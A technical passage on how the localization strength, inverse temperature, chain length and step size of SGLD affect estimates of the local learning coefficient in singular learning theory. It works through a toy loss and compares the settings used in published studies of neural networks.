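For the point (0,1) in the running example, the gap λ − λ′ is 1/4 and the origin is at distance 1. With n = 1,000,000 and β = 1/log n, t is about 72,400 and log t is about 11.2, so the balance is at γ ≈ 5.6. For (0,0.5), the balance is at γ ≈ 22, because halving the distance quadruples the required γ.

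The required γ depends on the gap per unit of squared distance, so the size of the network alone does not determine it. In a large network the gap can be much larger than 1/4, and a gap of 10 at distance 1 would put the balance at γ ≈ 224. But the distance often grows along with the gap. For example, suppose the loss is the sum of a hundred separate copies of the running example, each with its own x and y, and the chain is centred at (0,1) in every copy. The gap to the point where every copy is at its origin is 25, and the squared distance is 100, so the balance is still at γ ≈ 5.6.

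The formula also helps to interpret an early test by Lau and colleagues, who compared the two regions of the loss (w₁ − 1)²(w₁² + w₂²)⁴ by starting chains at (1.0, 0.3) and at the origin. With n = 1000, the balance for the first point is at γ ≈ 2.3, but they used γ = 0.2. With their γ, integrating the localized distribution numerically gives an estimate of about 0.35 at (1.0, 0.3) and nearly the same at the origin. But their estimates over 500 repeats clustered around the correct value at each point. The localization was too weak to separate the estimates, so the chains must have been too short to reach equilibrium.

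### A fixed γ fails as the data grow

If γ stays fixed while n increases, the exponential factor in R stays constant and the power of t grows without limit. The estimate then converges to the lowest coefficient on the whole set of minima, however far away the point with that coefficient lies. To prevent this, γ must grow at least in proportion to log t.

This growth is slow. Going from a thousand examples to a million raises log t from 5.0 to 11.2, so γ only needs to roughly double. If γ = c·log t, with c larger than 2(λ − λ′)/r², then R shrinks as a power of t and the more degenerate point's contribution to the average goes to zero. Where w* has a more degenerate neighbour on the same set of minima, the conjecture by Lau and colleagues must include the condition that γ grows at this rate.

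The failure at fixed γ can remain hidden until n is very large. With γ = 10, the exact estimate at (0,1) is 0.40 for n = 1000 and 0.44 for n = 1,000,000. It then falls to 0.40 for n = 10⁸ and 0.29 for n = 10¹², and its limit is 0.25. It rises at first because more data make the loss steeper relative to the Gaussian, which reduces a different error. An estimate that stays about the same as the dataset grows could therefore still have the wrong limit.

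### A strong pull also lowers the estimate

The obvious remedy is to make γ very large, but this creates an error of its own. Consider one direction u in which the loss is h·u². The localized density in that direction is proportional to exp(−(th + γ/2)u²), a Gaussian with variance 1/(2th + γ). The average of t·h·u² is then

½ · 2th / (2th + γ).

Without localization, a quadratic direction would contribute 1/2, which is the correct value. At γ = 2th it contributes only 1/4, and at γ = 18th it contributes 0.05. The Gaussian then confines the chain so tightly that the samples never reach the losses they would reach without it.

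*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives the formula for a loss that is quadratic in many directions. It adds up the same expression over all directions, and the total is half of MacKay's effective number of parameters, which counts the parameters that the data determine more firmly than the prior does. The ratio γ/t acts as a cutoff on a direction's curvature, 2h. A direction counts almost fully if its curvature is well above γ/t, and hardly at all if it is well below.

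When γ/t exceeds the curvature in every direction, the estimate is close to t/γ times the sum of all the h. Cai derives the same limit for a tight Gaussian. The sum measures how steep the loss is, but the local learning coefficient does not depend on steepness. In the running example, the coefficient is 1/2 at both (0,1) and (0,2), but h is b⁴, so at a very large γ the estimate at (0,2) would be sixteen times the estimate at (0,1).

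Ji and colleagues observed this regime in the language model Pythia-1B when they used a narrow Gaussian to estimate the coefficient separately for each of its 144 attention heads and feed-forward blocks. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the trace of the Fisher information matrix, which is the sum of the curvatures. At these settings, the estimates contained almost no information beyond total curvature, though they may still be useful.

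As γ increases, the pull affects the more degenerate directions first. If the loss in a direction is a²y⁴ and the Gaussian dominates, the average of t·a²y⁴ is 3ta²/γ². This falls as 1/γ², while the contribution of a quadratic direction falls only as 1/γ. Increasing γ can therefore widen the difference between two estimates while making both wrong.

### Estimates in the running example

For K = x²y⁴, we can work out both errors together. With the chain centred at (0,b) and y held fixed, x is Gaussian with variance 1/(γ + 2ty⁴), so the average of t·x²y⁴ is ty⁴/(γ + 2ty⁴). Integrating out x leaves a density for y proportional to

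(γ + 2ty⁴)^(−1/2) · exp(−γ(y−b)²/2),

and the estimate is

λ̂(0,b) = E[ ty⁴ / (γ + 2ty⁴) ],

averaged over that density. The table gives the result for a chain centred at (0,1), with two sizes of dataset, and for a chain centred at the origin. In each case β = 1/log n.

| γ | (0,1), n = 1,000 | (0,1), n = 1,000,000 | Origin, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
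| 10 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.50 | below 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.47 | below 0.01 |
| 145,000 | below 0.01 | 0.25 | below 0.01 |
| True coefficient | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

With a million examples, the estimate at (0,1) passes 0.375, halfway between the two coefficients, at γ ≈ 7. The balance formula gives 5.6, which is reasonably close given that it leaves out the constants. The estimate at (0,1) is within ten per cent of the true value for γ from slightly above 10 to about 16,000.

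At γ ≈ 145,000 the estimate returns to 0.25, its value at γ = 1. At γ = 1 the samples come mostly from around the origin, whereas at γ ≈ 145,000 they stay close to (0,1) but the Gaussian restricts x as much as the loss does. A user cannot tell from the estimate alone which of these has happened.

With a thousand examples, no value of γ avoids both errors. A pull strong enough to exclude the origin is also strong enough to compete with the loss, and the estimate never rises above about 0.43.

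As γ increases, the estimate at the origin starts to fall at a much smaller γ than the estimate at (0,1). The loss near the origin is small in every direction, so the Gaussian dominates once γ³ is comparable to 2t, or γ ≈ 52 for a million examples. At (0,1) this happens only when γ is comparable to 2t. No single γ therefore brings both estimates within ten per cent of their true values, although their order is correct at every γ from 5 to 145,000. At γ = 100 the estimate is 0.06 at the origin and 0.50 at (0,1), so the gap is almost twice its true size.

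A large γ can also make the estimates differ between points with the same coefficient. With a million examples and γ = 1000, the estimate is 0.50 at (0,1) but 0.35 at (0,0.36), because the strip of low loss is less steep there. The true coefficient is 1/2 at both points.

Choosing γ from a range in which the estimate hardly changes can still give the wrong coefficient. In the running example, the estimate at (0,1) stays near 0.50 from γ = 20 to γ = 1000, but it also stays near 0.25 for every γ below 1, where the Gaussian has almost no influence on which minima the chain samples. Someone who tried only small values would find a stable estimate and mistake the origin's coefficient for that of (0,1).

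Cai varied the width of the Gaussian for the loss u²v², with t = 10,000. The estimate based on the average loss stayed between 0.38 and 0.40 as γ fell from 1 to 0.0004. This stability does not show that the estimate was local, because every minimum of this loss has λ = 1/2 and so no neighbour with a smaller coefficient could lower it. At the strongest pull, γ = 400, the estimate was 1.73, more than three times the true coefficient. Cai attributes the erratic values at strong localization to a mixture of the pull, the slope of the loss, the step size and incomplete exploration, and recommends reporting results for several widths, since a single width cannot show which features of a curve depend on the width.

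### Points too close for any γ

The usable range of γ shrinks as the chosen point approaches the more degenerate one. At (0,b), excluding the origin requires γ to be above about log t/(2b²), which grows as b falls. Keeping the Gaussian weaker than the loss in the x direction requires γ to be below about 2tb⁴, which falls steeply with b. The two limits meet when b⁶ = log t/(4t), so the range closes when b is of order

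(log t / t)^(1/6).

For a million examples this is about 0.2.

The exact integral supports this. At (0,0.2), no value of γ gives an estimate above 0.25, although the true coefficient is 1/2. The estimate is close to 0.25 when γ is very small, has a second, lower peak of about 0.22 near γ = 125, and then falls toward zero. At (0,0.36), 1.8 times as far from the origin, the best estimate is about 0.43.

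The best value at (0,1) with n = 1000 is also 0.43. Rescaling x and y shows why: the exact estimate depends on t, b and γ only through tb⁶ and γb². Since tb⁶ is nearly the same at (0,1) with n = 1000 and at (0,0.36) with n = 1,000,000, these are almost the same problem on different scales. To halve the smallest distance at which the estimator can separate a point from the origin, t must be 64 times larger.

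The range of workable γ closes in this example because the curvature in the stiff direction falls as the point approaches the origin. This does not happen in the loss that Lau and colleagues used for their two-region test, where every point on the line is at least 1 away from the origin and the curvature across the line never falls below a fixed value. With enough data, some γ therefore works at every point on that line.

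### The published advice and current practice

Lau and colleagues recommend a γ of 1 to 10 for chains that move into a region of lower loss or whose values overflow. They combine this with a smaller step size and a longer chain, and avoid a larger γ because it can overwhelm the gradient of the loss. Their advice comes mostly from experience with deep linear networks.

They knew that neighbouring minima could cause trouble. In an early illustration with two-parameter losses, they compared sample paths at γ = 0.0001, 1 and 10,000, and noted that a weakly localized chain can move to points with different loss and different degeneracy. However, they did not base the range of 1 to 10 on the distance to a more degenerate point, and no fixed range could account for that distance.

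At (0,1) with a million examples, the recommended range covers almost the whole transition. The estimate rises from 0.25, the origin's coefficient, at γ = 1 to 0.44 at γ = 10. According to the balance formula, the pull can exclude a neighbour whose coefficient is lower by 1/4 only if that neighbour is more than about 0.75 away at γ = 10, or about 2.4 away at γ = 1. Following the advice helps avoid too strong a pull but does not ensure that the estimate describes the chosen point.

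Many experiments use values inside the recommended range. The appendix of *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) lists γ = 1 for four experiments and γ = 5 for another. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) uses the same localized distribution to measure how a model responds to changes in its data. Its γ of 1 came from a logarithmic sweep, and the paper leaves the robustness of this selection procedure to future work.

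Other experiments used values of γ far outside this range. Lau and colleagues used γ = 100 for their digit classifiers. They also tried 10 and 1000, and found that too strong a pull had a similar effect to too short a chain. Chen and Murfet report γ = 300 for recent work on Pythia-6.9B, a larger model in the same family as Pythia-1B. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) swept γ from 0.01 to 1,000,000 in a deep linear network and settled on 5000. That sweep was for a different quantity, the influence of individual training examples, and the paper chose the settings that best matched the effect of leaving examples out.

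These values are hard to compare because the cutoff on curvature is γ/t, and t also varies. Chen and Murfet give t = 10 for the Pythia-6.9B experiments, so the cutoff is 30. With γ = 10 and a million examples at β = 1/log n, the cutoff would be 0.00014, about 200,000 times lower. A direction that counts almost fully at the lower cutoff may contribute almost nothing at the higher one.

The same ratio appears in a theorem by Chen and Murfet, which shows that the estimate is insensitive to patterns in the data that the model has not learned. The theorem requires γ to exceed t times a bound on how fast the gradient can change, so at their settings the curvature must stay below 30. The proof therefore covers only chains on which the Gaussian pulls harder than the loss in every direction. By the formula for a quadratic direction, each direction then contributes less than 1/4 instead of 1/2. Chen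 and Murfet are unsure whether real models meet the condition, and cite a largest curvature of about 150 in a small image classifier.

In trained networks there may be no range of γ in which the estimate stays constant. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) estimated the coefficient of one trained model repeatedly, changing only the sampler, and found a log-linear relationship between γ and the estimate at several step sizes. The paper attributes this to the growth in parameter volume as the sampler becomes less localized. The quadratic formula offers another possible explanation. If a network's curvatures are spread evenly over many orders of magnitude, each tenfold increase in γ moves the cutoff past about the same number of directions, so it lowers the estimate by about the same amount. This trend can arise without a more degenerate point nearby,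 so it does not show whether such a point has affected the estimate.

### Many flat directions

In a large network, the chain's typical distance from w* can be much larger than its standard deviation in any one coordinate. Under the Gaussian, each completely flat coordinate has a standard deviation of 1/√γ, so with k flat directions the typical distance from w* is √(k/γ). With a million flat directions, this distance is 1000 for γ = 1 and about 316 for γ = 10. Keeping the chain within a distance of about 1 would require γ = 1,000,000.

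When the total distance is large, nearly all the samples lie far from w*, where the loss may have a different shape than it has near w*. A small ball around w*, like the one in the definition of λ(w*), would contain almost none of them. The chain does not necessarily get closer to a particular neighbour, however, because it still moves only about 1/√γ in that neighbour's direction.

Ji and colleagues measured how serious this is in Pythia-1B. They defined a region around the trained parameters where the model's predictions stay nearly the same, and ran chains on five individual components and on the full model at four stages of training. With γ = 100 and t = 636, none of the 48 chains ended inside the region. These chains had only 160 steps, too few for the pull to have much effect, so the noise determined how far they moved. Longer chains would have moved further before the pull balanced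 the noise.

By their calculation, limiting each weight's movement to 5% of its typical size requires γ ≈ 700,000, which implies a typical weight size of about 0.024. The Gaussian would therefore let a weight in a flat direction move by about 40 times its typical size at γ = 1, and by about 13 times at γ = 10.

With γ = 1,000,000, all 48 chains ended inside the region, but Ji and colleagues report that the gradient of the loss was then negligible and the chains were just sampling the Gaussian. The curvature cutoff helps explain why, since at γ = 700,000 and t = 636 a direction needs a curvature of about 1100 to contribute even half of what it should. For this model and these temperatures, they found no γ that kept the chain local while the loss still determined where it sampled.

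They concluded that the region has to be imposed directly, and in their main measurements they accept only parameters inside it. A hard boundary excludes distant minima without pulling parameters toward the centre, but the estimate inside it still depends on the temperature.

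## What the inverse temperature decides

A hard boundary can keep a chain near the chosen point, but the estimate still depends on t = nβ. The local learning coefficient is the limit, as t goes to infinity, of the slope of −log Z(t) plotted against log t. The average of tK is that slope at a single t, and it can be far from the limit.

The one-parameter loss K = 0.01u² + u⁴ has its only minimum at zero, where λ = 1/2 because the quadratic term dominates close to the minimum. At t = 100, the samples lie far enough out that the quartic term dominates instead, and the exact average of tK is 0.27, which is close to 1/4 even though this loss has no minimum with that coefficient. The average rises to 0.37 at t = 10,000 and 0.49 at t = 1,000,000, because a larger t means a lower temperature, and a colder chain samples lower losses, where the shape of the loss is closer to the one that defines λ.

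### How close two points can be

In the running example, K = x²y⁴, suppose a wall keeps x between −R and R, and y is held at b so that the origin cannot contribute. Around (0,b), the parameters with loss below 1/t form a strip of half-width 1/(√t·b²). If the strip is wider than the wall allows, the loss hardly varies inside the wall and the chain cannot detect its quadratic shape. This happens when b is below about

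t^(−1/4) · R^(−1/2).

For R = 1 and β = 1/log n, the limit is about 0.29 for a thousand examples and 0.06 for a million. The average of tK changes abruptly around the limit because the loss depends on the fourth power of b. It is 0.50 at twice the limit, 0.25 at the limit, and 0.02 at half the limit. With a million examples, a chain kept within 1 of the origin in each coordinate gives 0.24, so the two points have almost the same estimate at the limit.

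A smaller ball makes this worse. With R = 0.1, the limits rise to about 0.91 for a thousand examples and 0.19 for a million. A ball centred at (0,b) must have a radius below b to exclude the origin, and setting R = b gives a limit of t^(−1/6), or about 0.44 and 0.15 for the same sample sizes. The Gaussian's limit was of order (log t / t)^(1/6), so replacing the Gaussian with a hard ball removes only the logarithm.

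### Colder chains and the Gaussian

Without a hard boundary, lowering the temperature at a fixed γ gives more weight to a more degenerate neighbour, just as adding data does. At (0,1) with γ = 10, the exact estimate peaks at about 0.45 near t = 10,000, so no temperature gives the correct value of 1/2.

A colder chain helps only if the user also increases γ. If the user lowers the temperature alone and the estimate falls, the drop may come from the chain's weight moving to another minimum.

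### Variation between datasets

A colder chain is also more sensitive to the particular sample of data. Watanabe derives an expansion of the average loss when β is a constant divided by log n. Multiplying it by β and subtracting the loss at the minimum gives

λ̂ = λ + U_n · √(λβ/2) + a remainder of order β.

U_n varies randomly with the dataset and has mean zero. If some parameter reproduces the true distribution exactly, the variance of U_n is below 1, so at β = 1/log n the leading term has a standard deviation of at most √(λ/(2 log n)). For λ = 1/2 and n = 1000, this bound is 0.19, not much less than the gap of 0.25 between the two coefficients in the running example. With a million examples, the bound is still 0.13.

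The proof allows a tighter bound. Near the minima, the sample loss is K minus a random disturbance, and U_n is proportional to the average of this disturbance over the most degenerate minima. After rescaling, the disturbance has variance 2 at every minimum, so its average has variance at most 2. Watanabe then replaces a ratio of gamma functions with the simpler bound √λ. Keeping the ratio lowers the bound on the standard deviation to 0.15 for λ = 1/2 and 0.09 for λ = 1/4, again with n = 1000.

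Neither bound covers the remainder, which can be just as large at this sample size. Watanabe also proves that the leading term vanishes under a parity condition, which holds when the disturbance changes sign across the minima and its effects on the two sides cancel. This happens at (0,b), where the disturbance is proportional to x. The error there comes from the remainder, which for a quadratic loss has a standard deviation of β/√2, or 0.10. At (a,0), the disturbance is proportional to y², which never changes sign, so the leading term remains.

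Two estimates made on the same dataset share some of this noise. In the regression behind the running example, the dataset affects the estimates almost entirely through one number z, the standardized correlation between the inputs and the noise in the outputs. For a perfect sampler confined to a neighbourhood of each point, with n = 1000 and β = 1/log n, the estimates are approximately

λ̂(0,b) = 0.50 − 0.072z²,

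λ̂(a,0) = 0.25 − 0.091z − 0.020z² for positive a.

The middle term changes sign when a is negative. If both estimates use the same dataset, two points on the same half of the x-axis therefore have identical errors, which cancel in a comparison. Two points on opposite halves have leading errors of opposite sign, so their estimates differ by twice the leading error, or 0.18z, even though their coefficients are equal.

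Comparing (0,b) with (a,0) gives an intermediate result. The difference in their estimates averages about 0.20 instead of 0.25, and the estimates would rank the two points in the wrong order for about 7% of datasets with a thousand examples and about 2% of datasets with a million. Longer chains would not change these figures, since they assume a perfect sampler.

A warmer chain reduces this error, which comes from noise in the data, because the leading term is proportional to √β. With a million examples and t = 30, the bound for λ = 1/2 is only 0.003. But the smallest b that the chain can resolve with a wall at R = 1 is then 0.43, compared with 0.06 at β = 1/log n, so the estimate misses much of the local shape.

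### The temperatures that people use

Watanabe did not choose β = 1/log n to separate two points, and later experiments often choose t to suit the sampler.

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, used t = 30 for small transformers trained to solve regression problems from examples in their input. They tried a grid of temperatures and step sizes on a few training runs and looked for a range where the estimate did not depend on the step size. Within that range they chose the largest t, to get close to n/log n. The networks trained on 153.6 million sequences, so if n counts all of them, n/log n is about eight million, roughly 270,000 times the t they used.

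Carroll and colleagues also set γ = 0.01, which allows an equilibrium standard deviation of 10 in a flat direction. They kept the settings the same across networks to make the comparison fair, and accepted that some chains had not fully converged. They wanted to compare separately trained networks, which requires less resolution than comparing two nearby minima of one network.

In Watanabe's theorem, β falls as 1/log n, so t grows almost as fast as n. The theorem does not cover a fixed t. If t stays at 30 while n grows, β falls much faster, and the estimate approaches the average of tK at t = 30 instead of λ. More data then reduces the noise without improving the resolution.

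Estimates at a fixed t can still be useful if they are read as measurements at that scale. Chen and Murfet argue that in language models, rarer pairs of words begin to affect the estimate as β increases, because a chain at higher β is sensitive to smaller features of the data distribution. They note that studies of transformers have hardly examined the effect of β beyond choosing a workable value. If two points of one network differ at only one temperature, that is weak evidence that their coefficients differ, because the coefficients are defined in the limit of large t.

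### Multiplicity at a finite temperature

Cai measured how far estimates are from the limit at t = 10,000 and γ = 0.25, using two losses with coefficient 1/2. The first, u², has multiplicity one, and the second, u²v², has multiplicity two. The exact average of tK for u²v², with the chain centred at (0.2, 0.2), is 0.430. For u² it is almost exactly 0.5, although the finite step size raises it to 0.526.

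Over five runs, the estimates averaged 0.528 for u² (standard deviation 0.006) and 0.398 for u²v² (standard deviation 0.042). Both are close to the values expected at this temperature, but someone who read them as learning coefficients would conclude that the second loss is more degenerate.

The same error affects comparisons between points in one set of minima. The loss u²v² is zero on both axes, and λ is 1/2 at every minimum, but the multiplicity is two at the origin and one at every other minimum. At t = 10,000 and γ = 0.25, a perfect sampler centred at the origin would return about 0.43, while one confined to a region far from the origin would return about 0.50.

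Lowering the temperature hardly reduces the error from multiplicity. For a chain centred at the origin, Cai derives an error of about 1/(log(16t/γ²) − 0.577), which is 0.07 at these settings. Halving the error would require a t of about 14 billion, and reducing it to 0.01 would require about 10⁴¹. At any practical temperature, a difference of about 0.07 between two estimates could therefore come from multiplicity alone.

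### Estimators based on other averages

The variance of the sampled losses, like their average, can be used to estimate λ. The variance of tK approaches λ, so the estimate is t² times the variance of the losses. Imai (2019), in *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds*, introduced this estimator and proved that it converges to λ. It does not need the loss at w*, which helps when a network is still training and w* is not a true minimum. The advantage is smaller when comparing two points in the same set of minima, because they have the same lowest loss.

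Imai's expansion also implies that the leading error from the dataset is half as large as for the estimate based on the average loss. In a test with 1000 simulated datasets of 1000 examples each, he fitted a mixture of two normal distributions to data from a single normal distribution, for which λ = 3/4. The estimates averaged 0.764 with a standard deviation of 0.139. In this model, using the same formula with a colder posterior (β = 1) almost doubled the standard deviation, to 0.272.

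Imai reduced the scatter to 0.013 by averaging over a hundred simulated datasets. He could simulate them because he knew the distribution that produced the data. Someone with a trained network and one dataset would have to split the data, leaving fewer examples for each estimate.

The variance is also harder to measure from a chain. If tK follows the gamma distribution the theory predicts, the variance-based estimate needs about 2λ + 6 times as many independent samples as the estimate based on average loss to reach the same precision. That is seven times as many for λ = 1/2 and about two hundred times as many for λ = 100. Minibatch noise also adds to the variance, and multiplying by t² amplifies it. In Cai's tests, this noise raised the uncorrected estimates from about 0.5 to almost 7. Cai removed most of the excess by evaluating the loss 64 times at each sample and subtracting the estimated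 noise.

Takio and Suzuki (2025), in *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss*, average the model's predicted probabilities over the ordinary posterior, where β = 1, and use the loss of this averaged prediction on the data as the baseline instead of the loss at w*. They subtract this baseline from the average loss at β = 1/log n and multiply the difference by 1/log n.

Takio and Suzuki compared their estimator with Imai's and with an earlier one by Watanabe, which divides the change in average loss between two temperatures by the change in 1/β. They fitted a mixture of two Poisson distributions to 750 examples drawn from a single Poisson distribution, a case where λ is again 3/4.

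| Estimator | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Two temperatures, β = 1/log n and 1.5/log n | 0.777 | 0.23 |
| Two temperatures, β = 1/log n and 5/log n | 0.773 | 0.09 |
| Variance of the loss | 0.754 | 0.13 |
| Empirical loss | 0.758 | 0.07 |

The new estimator had about half the scatter of the variance-based one. The leading terms predict the opposite order, because the new baseline is too close to the loss at w* to affect the leading error. At 750 examples, the smaller terms and the sampling error evidently matter more. The variance is also more sensitive to a few bad samples. In one run on a different model, with λ = 1.25, the variance-based estimator gave 4.07 on an irregular chain and the new one gave 1.59.

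Less scatter makes it easier to order two points, but neither estimator changes where the chain goes. Imai, and Takio and Suzuki, sampled the whole posterior without localizing it at chosen points. If a localized chain starts at (0,b) and spends most of its time near the origin, the average and variance of tK both fall toward 1/4. The empirical-loss estimator uses the same average loss as the standard one, so it has the same error.

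The variance can still help detect a chain that covers two neighbourhoods. For a perfect sampler at fixed γ, the average-loss estimate minus the variance estimate equals the derivative of the average-loss estimate with respect to log t. If the two estimates agree, the average-loss estimate is locally stable in temperature. If the variance estimate is larger, a slightly colder chain would give a lower average-loss estimate, as happens when a more degenerate neighbour is gaining weight.

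This effect can be large in a network with large coefficients. If a chain divides its time equally between neighbourhoods with coefficients 50 and 40, the estimate from the average loss is 45. The estimate from the variance is 70, because the difference between the two neighbourhoods adds to the variance within each. In the running example, the effect adds at most 0.016, which would be too small to distinguish from noise.

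The two estimates can agree without being local, because both equal the same wrong coefficient if the chain has moved entirely to the more degenerate neighbourhood. A small disagreement can also arise when there is no other minimum. In Cai's test on u², the step size alone raised the expected variance-based estimate to 0.554, compared with 0.526 for the estimate based on average loss.

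## How chain length and step size decide what is reached

In the two-region test by Lau and colleagues, the chains gave the right coefficient at each point because they were short, even though γ was too small to separate the two estimates at equilibrium. A chain starts at w* and takes time to spread, so its early samples can come from near w* even if the distribution it would eventually sample lies mostly elsewhere.

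### How far a chain drifts before the Gaussian acts

In a completely flat direction, each SGLD step adds noise of variance ε and removes a fraction εγ/2 of the distance from w*. After T steps, the variance of the position is

(1 − exp(−εγT)) / γ.

In a direction where the loss is flat, the variance of a long chain's position is 1/γ, the same as that of the localizing Gaussian. For a short chain of T steps with step size ε, the variance is close to εT, so the chain typically moves about √(εT) in that direction. The variance takes about 2/(εγ) steps to level off. If a chain stops well before that, changing γ has almost no effect on where it goes.

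Stopping early also affects directions in which the loss does rise. If the loss is h·u² and the steps are small, the average of t·h·u² at step T is ½(1 − exp(−2εthT)). When the exponent is small, this is about εthT, which is proportional to the steepness h. A strong Gaussian pull has the same effect, because it makes the average about th/γ. The two averages match when γ = 1/(εT), so a chain that stops after T steps behaves roughly like a long chain with that much localization. This is consistent with what Lau and colleagues saw in their digit classifiers, where the effect of too strong a pull resembled that of stopping the chain too early.

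### The reach of published chains

Published step sizes and chain lengths are enough to work out both quantities.

| Model | ε | T | γ | Reach | Steps before the Gaussian acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep linear networks, about 1,000 parameters | 5×10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 1 | 0.07 | 4 million |
| Deep linear networks, about 100 million parameters | 2×10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 1 | 0.03 | 100 million |
| ResNet18 | 2×10⁻⁷ | 3,000 | 1 | 0.02 | 10 million |
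| Pythia-1B, one attention head | 2.5×10⁻⁵ | 160 | 0.012 | 0.06 | 6.7 million |
| Pythia-1B, all parameters | 5×10⁻⁶ | 210 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 4 million |
| Small models, larger steps | 10⁻³ | 2,000 | 1 | 1.4 | 2,000 |
| Small models, smaller steps | 10⁻⁵ | 2,000 | 1 | 0.14 | 200,000 |

The first three rows come from Lau and colleagues, and the next two from a sweep over training checkpoints by Ji and colleagues. In all five, the chain runs for less than 1% of the steps the Gaussian needs. For the largest deep linear networks, γ would have to be around 1,000 to limit the drift, so a value between 1 and 10, as Lau and colleagues advise, makes no practical difference.

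The last two rows come from *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*. Both experiments use γ = 1 and 2,000 steps, but their step sizes differ by a factor of 100, so the same γ can have quite different effects. The Gaussian reduces the spread from 1.4 to about 0.9 with the larger steps, but does almost nothing with the smaller ones.

In the large networks that Hitchcock and Hoogland studied, the region a chain covers in practice along flat directions depends mostly on the step size and the number of steps.

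Whether a reach is small depends on the size of the weights. Lau and colleagues drew the weights of their deep linear networks from a standard Gaussian before lowering the rank of some matrices, so a reach of 0.03 is about 3% of a typical weight. In Pythia-1B, a typical weight is about 0.024, so a reach of 0.06 is more than twice that size.

Reach also tends to shrink as networks grow. Lau and colleagues found that larger models need smaller steps to stay stable, and they ran longer chains to compensate. But between their smallest and largest networks, they cut the step size by a factor of 25 and ran only five times as many steps, so the reach fell by more than half. Ji and colleagues also reduced the step size by hand for larger parts of the model, so their estimates for one head and for the whole network describe regions of different widths.

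Their chains were also very short for the temperature. At t = 1.77 and 160 steps, a direction in one attention head settles before the chain ends only if its curvature (2h) is well above 140. Directions with lower curvature contribute in proportion to their curvature. The reported averages include every update, even those from the nominal burn-in period, which lowers the averages further.

### The two-region test again

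In the two-region test, the chain on the line started 1.04 from the more degenerate minimum at the origin. The Gaussian had a standard deviation of 2.2, wide enough to include both regions, and would have taken about 100,000 steps to affect the chain. The chain ran for 5,000 steps, which gave it a reach of about 0.7 along the line. It settled in about 50 steps across the line, where the loss is steep. It therefore had time to sample the loss around its starting point, but usually not to spend long near the origin.

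Much of the separation between the two estimates must have come from the short run. The ridge of higher loss between the two points doesn't explain it, because tK never exceeds about 1.4 on the straight path between them, which slows a chain without stopping it. A few chains may have crossed before the run ended, but they would have spent only part of it on the other side. With the same γ and a few hundred thousand steps, the two estimates should have moved closer together.

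The test shows that SGLD can separate two minima of the same loss that have different coefficients, but not that the localized distribution separates them. Repeating the test with a much longer chain might give a different answer.

### The drift toward the origin

The running example, K = x²y⁴, is simple enough to calculate how long a chain stays local. Suppose the chain starts at (0,b) and γ is too small to matter. The loss pushes x back by a fraction εtb⁴ at each step, so x settles after about

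1/(εtb⁴) steps.

From then on, x has variance 1/(2ty⁴) at each height y. The gradient moves y by −2εt·x²y³ per step, which averages to −ε/y over x. The chain therefore drifts toward the origin even though the loss is zero along the whole y-axis. The strip of low loss widens toward the origin, and whenever noise moves the chain off the axis, the gradient pushes it in that direction.

This drift lowers y² by 2ε per step on average, while the noise raises it by ε. The net loss is ε per step, so the expected time to reach the origin is

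b²/ε steps.

Arrival times vary a lot between chains. The probability of arriving within T steps is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds b²/(εT). About 2% of chains arrive within a tenth of the expected time, 26% within a quarter of it, and half within 42% of it. A fifth take longer than the expected time.

A chain that stops between the settling time and the arrival time gives the local value. The change in x² shows this directly. On average, one step changes x² by ε(1 − 2tK), because noise adds ε and the loss removes 2εtK. Adding this up over a run that starts at x = 0 gives

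average of tK = ½ · (1 − E[x_T²] / (εT)),

where x_T is the value of x after T steps. At the very beginning x moves freely, so E[x_T²] equals εT and the estimate is zero. Once the loss confines x, the ratio becomes small and the estimate approaches 1/2. After the chain reaches the origin it can wander along the x-axis, where x² grows at half the free rate, and the estimate falls toward 1/4.

With n = 1000 and the step size that Lau and colleagues used at the origin, ε = 0.0005, a chain started at (0,1) would settle in about 14 steps. Half of such chains would reach the origin within about 850 steps, and the average time to reach it would be 2,000 steps. Their γ of 1 would lengthen that average by at most a third. Most of a 10,000-step run like theirs would therefore take place after the chain had reached the origin.

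A stronger Gaussian can keep the chain near its start, but only if γ exceeds 8/b². Below that value, the drift toward the origin is stronger than the Gaussian's pull at every point between the origin and (0,b), so the chain has no equilibrium near its start. For (0,1) the threshold is 8, so most values in the recommended range of 1 to 10 only delay the chain's arrival at the origin.

### Points that a short chain can separate

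The arrival time is longer than the settling time by a factor of tb⁶, whatever the step size. Smaller steps lengthen both times by the same factor, so they don't widen the relative gap between them.

For a million examples and β = 1/log n, t is about 72,400. The times below use ε = 1.4×10⁻⁶, which reduces x by a tenth per step at (0,1).

| Starting point | Steps for x to settle | Steps until half the chains reach the origin |
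|---|---|---|
| (0,1) | 10 | 306,000 |
| (0,0.5) | 160 | 76,000 |
| (0,0.36) | 600 | 40,000 |
| (0,0.2) | 6,300 | 12,000 |

A chain of 20,000 steps would give an estimate close to 1/2 at both (0,1) and (0,0.5). Any run started at the origin would average at most 1/4, by the same argument applied to y². With γ = 1, a perfect sampler would give about 1/4 at both (0,1) and the origin. Stopping a chain before it reaches equilibrium can therefore distinguish points that sampling from the equilibrium distribution would not.

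At (0,0.2) the two times are too close together for this to work. The gap between them closes when tb⁶ is about 1, which means b is of order t^(−1/6), the same limit as for a hard ball of radius b. Even with a well-chosen length, a chain can't resolve points closer to the origin than a hard ball can, because both have to leave enough room for the loss to confine x.

The choice of length also requires knowing b, the distance to the more degenerate point. In a trained network nobody knows it.

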